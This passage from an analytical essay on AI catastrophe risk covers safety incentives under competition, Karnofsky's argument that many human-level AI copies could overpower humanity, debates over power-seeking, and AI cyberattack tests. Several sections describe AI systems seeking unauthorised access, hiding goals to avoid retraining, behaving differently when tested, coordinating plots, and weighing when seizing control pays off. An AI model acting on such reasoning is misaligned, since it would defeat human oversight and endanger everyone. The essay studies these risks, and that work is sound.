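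The Chinese developer Moonshot accepted lower performance from one of its models before any accident. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Moonshot had particular reason to be careful because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Once the weights are public, a developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its use.

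Limiting the model's hacking ability doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much. In December 2026 the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reported that the model led all models with public weights on a general index of AI ability. Most customers don't buy a model to attack computer networks, so the company gave up something that few of them wanted. The precaution was also partial. Moonshot released a model that was less skilled at hacking than it could have been, but still much better than its predecessor, which had scored only 33% on the same test. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

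### When rivalry makes products safer

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change what is profitable for companies. For example, when the European programme Euro NCAP began publishing crash-test ratings in 1997, carmakers objected that no car could achieve four stars, but Volvo did so within months. The Rover 100 got one star and sold so badly afterwards that its maker soon stopped producing it. Carmakers still competed as hard as before, but the ratings showed buyers which cars were safer, which gave manufacturers a reason to compete on safety as well as price.

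This worked because the person who buys a safe car is usually the person it protects. AI companies have the same reason to make products that don't leak customers' data or delete their files. But a customer who pays extra for a model less likely to help cause a global disaster gets almost none of the benefit, because everybody else on Earth shares it. Competition for customers should therefore produce reliable assistants but do little to prevent such a disaster. Some safety methods serve both purposes. For example, monitoring that catches an agent deleting files may also catch it copying itself to another computer. But a company that spends only as much on safety as customers will pay for will spend too little on preventing global disasters.

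AI safety is also harder to rate than crash protection, because current models often detect signs that they may be in a test and may respond differently, unlike a car heading for a test barrier. If companies competed for a published score, some might train their models to do well on the test without making them any safer.

Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out how much liability would give a single company the same incentives as society. The share of the harm that the company pays for must equal its share of the product's total benefits, which are its profit plus its customers' gains. For example, if a product would bring its maker $1 billion in profit and its customers $3 billion in benefits, the maker should pay for a quarter of any harm. If it had to pay for all the harm while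 receiving a quarter of the benefits, it would hold back products that were worth the risk.

When two companies compete, each may release a product early to gain an advantage over the other. Choi and colleagues find that this temptation is stronger when being first brings a larger advantage and when the companies' technologies are more similar. If the technologies are similar and one company's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a company that waits will probably lose customers to the rival. But competition can also make companies too cautious. When testing before release is unreliable, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal the problems. This second result assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which would not be true of an AI system that had already escaped human control.

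Liability can also change the calculation in Tan's model. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out because it hits both players equally, but a penalty that only the responsible company pays makes leading less attractive. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of failure, leading beat following by 10, so a penalty of more than 50 for causing a catastrophe would make it better to let the rival go first. Tan likewise finds in *The Suicide Region* that enough private liability makes waiting worthwhile again.

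The penalty would be hard to collect. A company can't pay more than it is worth, and after an existential catastrophe there might be no court to order it to pay. Governments would instead have to penalise companies for near misses and careless practices, or require them to buy insurance before releasing a system. Even when a company can be made to pay, liability doesn't always stop it from rushing a product. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing could have foreseen that crashes would be very expensive, and these cost it more than $20 billion.

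Shared standards directly limit how much a team can gain by being careless. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, suppose that an inspector prevented every team from choosing a safety level below 0.85. The second team could then gain at most 0.15 by being less careful than a completely safe leader, which is not enough to make up the lead. The leader could choose complete safety and still win, so the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to zero. Because the same team would win as before, leading companies have a selfish reason to support such a rule. In the University of Chicago article, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep pace with careless rivals. This may help to explain why a company in the race has asked for somebody to slow it down, as *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi,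 Mills and Fried, 2026) reports.

The rule works only if it covers every team close to the lead and an inspector can measure safety well enough to enforce it. In Gan's model, a company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord of September 2026 commits the six companies to safety controls and audits, which may raise safety effort. But it sets no penalties or speed limit, and Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. OpenAI has since proposed going further by requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they take AI past agreed limits (summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a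 model, but OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or said how a developer would pass.

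## How AI at human level could overpower humanity

Competition makes it more likely that somebody will release an AI system with bad goals. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and gathering more resources. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. A single rogue system with the abilities of a skilled person seems about as dangerous as a talented criminal, which societies can survive, but Karnofsky argues that there would be far more than one.

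Karnofsky compares such AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would find that alarming, even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth. The essay covers only whether AIs could win, not why they might attack.

### The population argument

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 operations and that running a copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

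10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough to run more than 300 million copies for a year each. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age; Karnofsky puts the share at 5 to 10%. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one.

The result depends entirely on the ratio between the two inputs, and both are very uncertain:

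| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies for one year | Share of working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million | 6% |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | 3.2 million | 0.06% |

The second row uses Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run the model. Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central estimates would produce more copies than his own figures, because the central estimate for training is also higher. But a model that must reason at great length to match a person's work needs more computing power for each day of work, which reduces the effective population.

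Karnofsky regards several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions. This growth would be a feedback loop in numbers rather than intelligence. Someone who doubts that AI could rapidly improve itself may also doubt that it could rapidly multiply. But the argument does not need the loop if people build the hardware themselves.

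### How many AI workers could hardware run?

In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match. According to its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, the models were producing about 19 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took a person an hour, which would make it equal to that of only 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

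Dividing the hardware's speed by a common estimate for the human brain, 10^15 operations per second, gives about 116,000 workers, one-sixtieth of the median. The estimate thus depends as much on the choice of method as on the number of chips. 01.me's March 2026 blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* put the figure for the whole world at 6.8 million, based partly on how many AI workers the industry's revenue could pay for.

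Forecasts for the next generation of hardware are much higher. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run, based on forecasts of the supply of a type of memory that limits chip production. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they could supply the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Efficiency is rising as well as chip supply. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

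Karnofsky imagined his population for about 2036, but on these estimates companies may have enough hardware to run it by the end of 2027. Delays in building data centres could push that date back. The estimates also count hours of work without measuring its quality. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the leading ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The chips will also belong to many companies and run many different models, whereas Karnofsky's copies all come from one developer and one training run.

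Who holds power also depends on more than numbers. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British civil servants administered an India of nearly 300 million people, with the help of an army and many Indian officials. The success of an AI population, small or large, might similarly depend on how much human help it has.

### Why AIs might want power

Karnofsky's essay shows at most that AIs could win a war against humanity, and leaves open why they would start one. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different agents will seek power, resources and survival because these help with most goals. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell shoes could both use more computers, and both would be less likely to achieve their goals if someone deleted them.

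In a paper from June 2026, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's 2012 definition of the thesis runs together two claims that need separate support, and that an argument for catastrophe needs a third claim that is stronger still:

1. *Goal realisation*: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

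Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people try to earn a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anybody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

Defenders of the third claim usually reply that a misaligned AI would lack these scruples, but a slightly misaligned AI might keep nearly all of them. Thorstad says the argument needs one of two severe kinds of misalignment. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about whether humans lose control. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about something else that the gains within its reach outweigh the harm to people.

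A simple calculation shows how these kinds of misalignment interact with ability. Suppose that an attempt to seize control succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth *G* to the agent's other goals, but the agent counts the harm to people as a cost, *H*. Failure costs it *L*, because people would delete or retrain it. An attempt is worthwhile for the agent only if

*p*(*G* − *H*) > (1 − *p*)*L*.

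Underweighting lowers *H*, and swamping raises *G*. If the agent has a 50% chance of success, *G* − *H* only has to exceed *L*. If it has a 1% chance, *G* − *H* has to exceed 99 times *L*. An AI of human ability acting alone would have a very small chance, so it would need a much more extreme motive than a superintelligence would. The exception is an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, since it has little to lose and *L* may be close to zero.

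### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to derive power-seeking mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that choose the best route through a set of possible states. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of three other states, and that it values all four differently. There are 24 ways to assign four values to four states, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them. In the other 18, a patient agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under most ways of rearranging an agent's values, keeping more options open is at least as likely to be best as giving them up. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would therefore tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

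Thorstad has three replies. The first is that an agent can avoid shutdown without deciding to disempower anyone. It may want to keep running to save the whales, for example. Disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued.

Thorstad's second reply is that counting states leads to odd conclusions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, an enormous network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so the theorems imply that most agents would tend to go there. If so, developers could solve the problem by telling their systems about Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead treat Dreamland as much the same as being shut down, the number of states doesn't determine its behaviour.

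Lastly, training does not rearrange values at random. Thorstad would like to help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime, but it doesn't follow that he is law-abiding by luck. The same reasoning applies to a model that developers train on human writing and reward for being helpful.

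These replies largely succeed against the theorems, which support the claim that power is useful but give little evidence of how far a trained model would go to get it. Dung defends the stronger claim in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, whose fourth premise is that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for many misaligned goals. After Leong (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that this reasoning proves too much, since power is useful to humans too. Dung answered that a human agent who was unified, powerful enough and completely indifferent to other people would plausibly try to take control of humanity. But he conceded that the outcome is hard to predict if the agent is less unified or less than fully misaligned.

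Dung's concession makes the argument depend heavily on how badly training goes wrong, and today's language models don't seem completely indifferent to people. Defenders can still reply that a single badly misaligned model might be enough for a catastrophe if its developer ran millions of copies, so a wide range of agents wouldn't have to seek control. They can also reply that a model might acquire hostile aims directly from training, as the models that learned to cheat at programming seem to have done, without first working out that power would be useful.

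Recent incidents fit the second of Thorstad's claims better than the third, which nobody has established. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents sought unauthorised access because it helped them with a test, but nothing suggests that they would have sacrificed humanity for a higher score.

### Would AIs side with each other?

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs could not be relied on to protect humanity if AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He still considers the balance of power a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI. Many companies and governments have advanced AI, so if some AIs tried to seize control, others might help people stop them, and no single system could bring down civilisation.

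This reply assumes what the objection disputes. AIs whose goals conflict with ours may also have goals that conflict with each other. A system whose goal is to maximise its own test score and another whose goal is to produce as much text as possible might both gain from escaping human control, but they would then be rivals for the same computers. Even two copies of one model could be rivals if each copy's goal were a high score for itself.

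Keeping a plot secret would also be a problem. Suppose that a plot needs 500 AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of revealing it, perhaps because people reward systems that report plots. The chance that all 500 keep quiet is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If they were all copies of one model that nearly always made the same choice, the chance could be close to 99%. Copies are therefore much more plausible conspirators than a mixture of models from rival companies. But even copies do not always act alike, as Claude Mythos 5's varying conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise showed, and such variation makes it harder for them to carry out a plan together.

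Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people who have mostly kept the peace start fighting as soon as they see a chance to win together. Revolutions do surprise governments, but many fail because the rebels can't agree or because informers betray them. Developers can also inspect their models' messages and at least some of their reasoning, while governments can't read their citizens' thoughts. This advantage would shrink if models got better at reasoning without writing anything down.

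### Trade or war?

AIs with unusual goals might work and trade with humans instead of fighting them. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights and, once they have them, to trade their labour for property. Since trade benefits both sides, he thinks such AIs might well be good for humans overall.

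The critic in the forum discussion of Dung's paper gave an economic reason to expect this. War destroys things that both sides want, so if they agree about who would win, there is some division of resources that both prefer to fighting. This is true even if they don't like each other. Standard economic models describe people, companies and countries as entirely selfish, yet rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs. The critic added that most people expect genetically engineered humans to trade with everyone else, even if they became much cleverer, and asked why AIs should be different.

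Another participant replied that the two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose that AIs and humans are contesting resources worth 100, the winner of a war would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. Neither side will accept less than it expects to get from a war:

| AIs' estimate of their chance of winning | Humans' estimate of the AIs' chance | Least the AIs accept | Least humans accept | Can they agree? |
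|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 99% | 50% | 89 | 40 | No |
| 99% | 99% | 89 | 0 | Yes |

In the second case, the two sides together demand 129 out of 100, so they fight. Countries can judge each other's strength partly from past wars, but nobody has experience of a war with AI, so serious misjudgements seem more likely.

In the third case the sides can agree, but the agreement leaves humans with at most 11, so peace might not be very comforting. Peaceful bargains reflect what each side could get by force, so trade protects people well only while they remain strong. There is more hope with AI of human ability than with superintelligence, because people would still have much to offer and could put up a serious fight.

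The participant also doubted that AIs could make credible promises to people. If AIs grew more powerful every year, people would have to trust them to honour today's agreement even once the AIs no longer needed to. Past societies have often dispossessed groups that consumed much and produced little, such as landlords after communist revolutions.

The critic answered that although humans often misjudge each other and break promises, most live in peace at any given time. The critic did not object to calling a war involving AIs plausible, meaning it had a chance above 10%. But the critic denied that war was the default outcome and doubted that it would divide cleanly into humans against AIs. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since even a 10% chance of a war that humanity might permanently lose would be a very serious risk.

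Barnett's peaceful route also requires institutions that do not yet exist. Today, an AI cannot own property or enforce a contract. If developers discover that it has unwanted goals, they will probably retrain it, which gives it a reason to hide those goals until it has something to gain by revealing them.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

A hostile population of AIs would still need a way to harm people on a vast scale. In 2025 researchers at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause. They found that nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it, and that pandemics were a bigger threat.

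Human extinction would be hard to cause because people are numerous, widely scattered and able to adapt. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, many of them in remote places. The attacker would have to find them or make their surroundings uninhabitable. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while concealing its purpose, and survive without human support. These requirements make an accidental extinction much less likely than an accidental disaster.

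The study is good evidence against the idea that an AI could easily wipe out humanity with existing weapons. It doesn't rule extinction out, and critics have objected that it is little comfort to learn that a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. An AI might also combine several threats or use a method that nobody has studied. But a superintelligence could more plausibly find a method that human experts can't think of than AIs of human ability could, even in very large numbers.

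AIs could also permanently take control while leaving people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step towards an existential catastrophe does not establish the rest, so this outcome needs its own argument. A takeover might require much less killing than extinction, but the AIs would have to prevent people from ever regaining control. Human conquerors have rarely kept an empire for more than a few centuries. AIs might do better because they don't age and can copy themselves, though past cases can't show how stable their rule would be.

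### What AI can already do to computer networks

AI's abilities are easiest to measure in cyberattacks, which don't require a body. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route in. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

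In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%.

Those conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company might notice an intruder and shut it out within five hours, so the result doesn't show that the public version of the model could break into one. But a model might evade its safeguards, and many organisations have no one watching their networks at night.

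The test supports an important part of Karnofsky's argument by showing that a model with uneven abilities can do difficult, specialised work cheaply and without supervision, so many copies could attack many targets at once. Defenders can also use copies to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more will depend partly on how quickly organisations install the repairs.

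AIs would need much more than access to computer networks to take over the world. An AI that breaks into a network may be able to steal money or data, but it can't grow food or make computer chips, and it would depend on people for electricity and repairs. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs could probably find a way to avoid being shut down and then gather the resources it needed. With today's robots, that would take a long time and a lot of human help, which would give people many chances to notice. Karnofsky also expects companies and armies to put AI in charge of more and more robots and weapons because it is useful. If they do, AIs will gradually gain control of the physical systems they now lack, without having to seize them.

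## How catastrophe could come without an AI takeover

People might give control to AI one useful task at a time and later find that they can't take it back. They might also use AI in ways that slowly weaken society until it can't survive a crisis, or use it to make weapons that nobody can defend against. None of these routes requires an AI that seeks power, so Thorstad's objections to arguments about power-seeking don't apply to them.

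### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. People influence them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. People also have influence without trying to use it, because the systems depend on their work. Companies need workers, workers spend their wages, and so companies make what workers want. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

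Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and so has to avoid angering them too much. Culture has a similar limit, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and spread most of the ideas, these limits would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of human influence gradual disempowerment, and think it could become global and permanent.

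When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work might leave workers few other tasks to move to. The change might also look harmless for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

### One country, thirty years

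Suppose a rich democracy has a national income of 1 trillion a year, and its government taxes wages and profits at 30%. Over thirty years, AI takes over most of the work. National income quadruples, but total wages stay the same.

| Billions a year | At the start | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 600 |
| Profits | 400 | 3,400 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 180 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 1,020 |
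| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 15% |

Workers are no poorer than before, but the government now gets most of its money from somewhere else.

The change begins when companies that let AI choose suppliers and set budgets undercut companies whose managers check every decision, so those managers stop checking. Young people see no point in training for jobs that AI will soon do, and after a few years fewer people could take the work back. The most automated companies spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits on AI and on advertising that makes those limits unpopular.

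Voters could demand a share of the new wealth, and the government could pay everyone a basic income from taxes on AI profits. This would solve poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can shift the burden onto the system doing the correcting. Here, the economy would no longer have to serve people by itself, so they would rely on the state to keep serving them.

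The state is also automating, partly because rival countries are. AI drafts laws, advises officials on what the laws mean, and helps police predict unrest. Fewer officials and soldiers remain who could refuse an order, and a general strike would stop much less of the economy than it once would have. Most people get their news and advice, and some of their companionship, from AI products whose owners benefit from further automation.

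Elections continue, and one year a party wins by promising to return decisions to people. It finds that hospitals and power grids can't run without AI and that few people remember how they used to run. Large companies threaten to move to a neighbouring country with looser rules, and the new government gives up.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obey would not be enough to prevent it.

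The nearest existing comparison is with countries that live off oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares future governments with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't need the citizens' labour. The paper claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public services and many government jobs. Their citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay a good deal of tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government barely needs its people.

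### Could people take decisions back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in accounts like this are far too passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new political movements and revolts. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. The same decline is also unlikely to happen everywhere at once, because the European Union has strong protections for workers and China's government tightly controls how companies use AI.

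There is already some resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby.

History gives this objection only partial support. The machine-breakers failed to get rid of the machines. British workers gained much more in the following century through unions and the vote, when employers needed their labour and the state needed them as soldiers. If that need was the source of their power, workers whom AI had already replaced would be in a weaker position. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while employers and the state still need people. *Position* likewise argues that governments should introduce taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Such taxes would give people an income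 but wouldn't make the government need them again.

People who own shares in AI companies might keep their influence even if workers lost theirs. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs owned more productive assets, so the example shows that particular owners can lose out, not that ownership in general will stop giving people control.

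Disempowerment must also be permanent to be an existential catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, it is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. People often delegate while keeping the ability to change the rules or dismiss whoever is in charge. In the imaginary country, the new government gave up because reversal was expensive, but a more determined government might have accepted the cost. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that a country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind less scrupulous rivals, which would make reversal dangerous as well as expensive. Whether disempowerment would last therefore depends heavily on whether countries could agree to reverse it together.

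### Selection for less restrained AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will change what kind of AI people delegate to, as well as how much they delegate. Natural selection can operate wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI agents vary, companies copy the successful ones, and the more useful ones spread. Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" agents, whose traits increase AI's influence at people's expense. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the word to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI, because this reduces human control.

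For example, suppose most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a few tell them not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser rule have more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies adopt the looser rule, and it spreads without anyone having to design a lawless population of agents. If 1% of agents start with the looser rule, and their numbers grow 5% faster than the others' each time companies replace their agents, they will be in the majority after about 95 replacements. That would take about eight years if companies replaced their agents every month, and an advantage of 10% would roughly halve the time.

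The argument's weakness is that people do the selecting. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by keeping the tame animals, and regulators could do something similar by fining companies until the looser rule was no longer profitable. A few developers also supply most of the agents, so they could correct many at once.

A dog breeder can see which dogs bite, but a company may see only that an AI agent met its sales target. Selection will favour law-abiding agents if inspectors catch most violations, and agents that hide their violations well if inspectors catch few. Hendrycks expects oversight to shrink because a company that hasn't needed to correct an agent for months or years will want to save the cost of checking it. Some later steps in Hendrycks's story involve AI that designs its own successors very quickly, but selection among agents of roughly human ability requires only that customers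 prefer the more profitable ones.

### How far the handover has gone

Most workplaces have not handed much over to AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 16% of US employees said they used AI at work daily in the third quarter of the year, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year.

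These figures measure use rather than delegation. An employee who has a chatbot tidy emails every morning is a daily user but has given up no authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real chatbot conversations for signs of disempowerment, makes a similar distinction. Deferring to an AI isn't necessarily a problem, but it becomes one if it distorts a person's view of reality or leads to judgements that aren't really their own. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents, so disempowerment could begin while people still appear to be doing the work.

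AI companies have gone much further than most in handing work to AI. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People can still decide what the code should do, but the more code there is, the harder it is for them to read it closely.

That November, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will give authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei as saying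 in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". But Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

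Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but a government could lose control without deciding to give it up. If it uses AI to assess taxes, rank patients for treatment, draft laws and predict crime, it has delegated only individual tasks, but together they make up a large part of governing. According to Mills, some AI leaders worry privately that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that they think voters can still hurt them.

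### When small harms add up

A society could also become more fragile without giving up control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity's future, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems threatens civilisation by itself, but then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and because hardly anyone trusts official information, governments can't restore order. Regional conflicts grow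 into larger wars.

A calculation shows how this differs from a decisive event. Suppose that a society can survive any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100. Each year, disruptions from AI reduce resilience by 8 and repairs restore 5, so after twenty years resilience has fallen to 40. A shock of 50, which the society could have survived at the start, now causes a collapse. A decisive event is more like a shock of 200, which would have been fatal at any time. People could prevent that only by stopping the event itself, but they could prevent the slower collapse by reducing any of the disruptions or repairing the damage faster. If repairs restored 8 a year, for example, resilience would stay at 100.

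The same calculation shows why accumulative risk is hard to measure. The outcome depends on the small difference between damage and repair, both of which are uncertain. If each figure could be wrong by 2 in either direction, resilience might not fall at all, or it might run out in less than fifteen years. Harms also interact, so measuring each one separately and adding up the results would give too low a total. For example, a faked video does more damage when people already distrust the news. Resilience itself has no agreed unit and may be visible only when a shock tests it.

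Kasirzadeh accepts that the model is complex but sees this as an advantage because it reflects how societies work. She proposes simulations and a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These measures would be useful whether or not the risk is existential. But until someone can estimate where the threshold lies, it will be hard to tell a society that is approaching collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

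Farming is one example of how useful technology can reduce resilience. An expert on food and water quoted in *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that over-reliance on any one technique makes farmers less resilient, because resilience comes from a variety of crops, methods and tools. If most farmers followed the same AI system's advice, yields might rise for years while farmers lost the knowledge needed to manage without it. A fault in that system could then affect all their harvests at once.

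Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 is also evidence of resilience, since connections spread help as well as harm. Scientists in several countries developed vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered. Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better.

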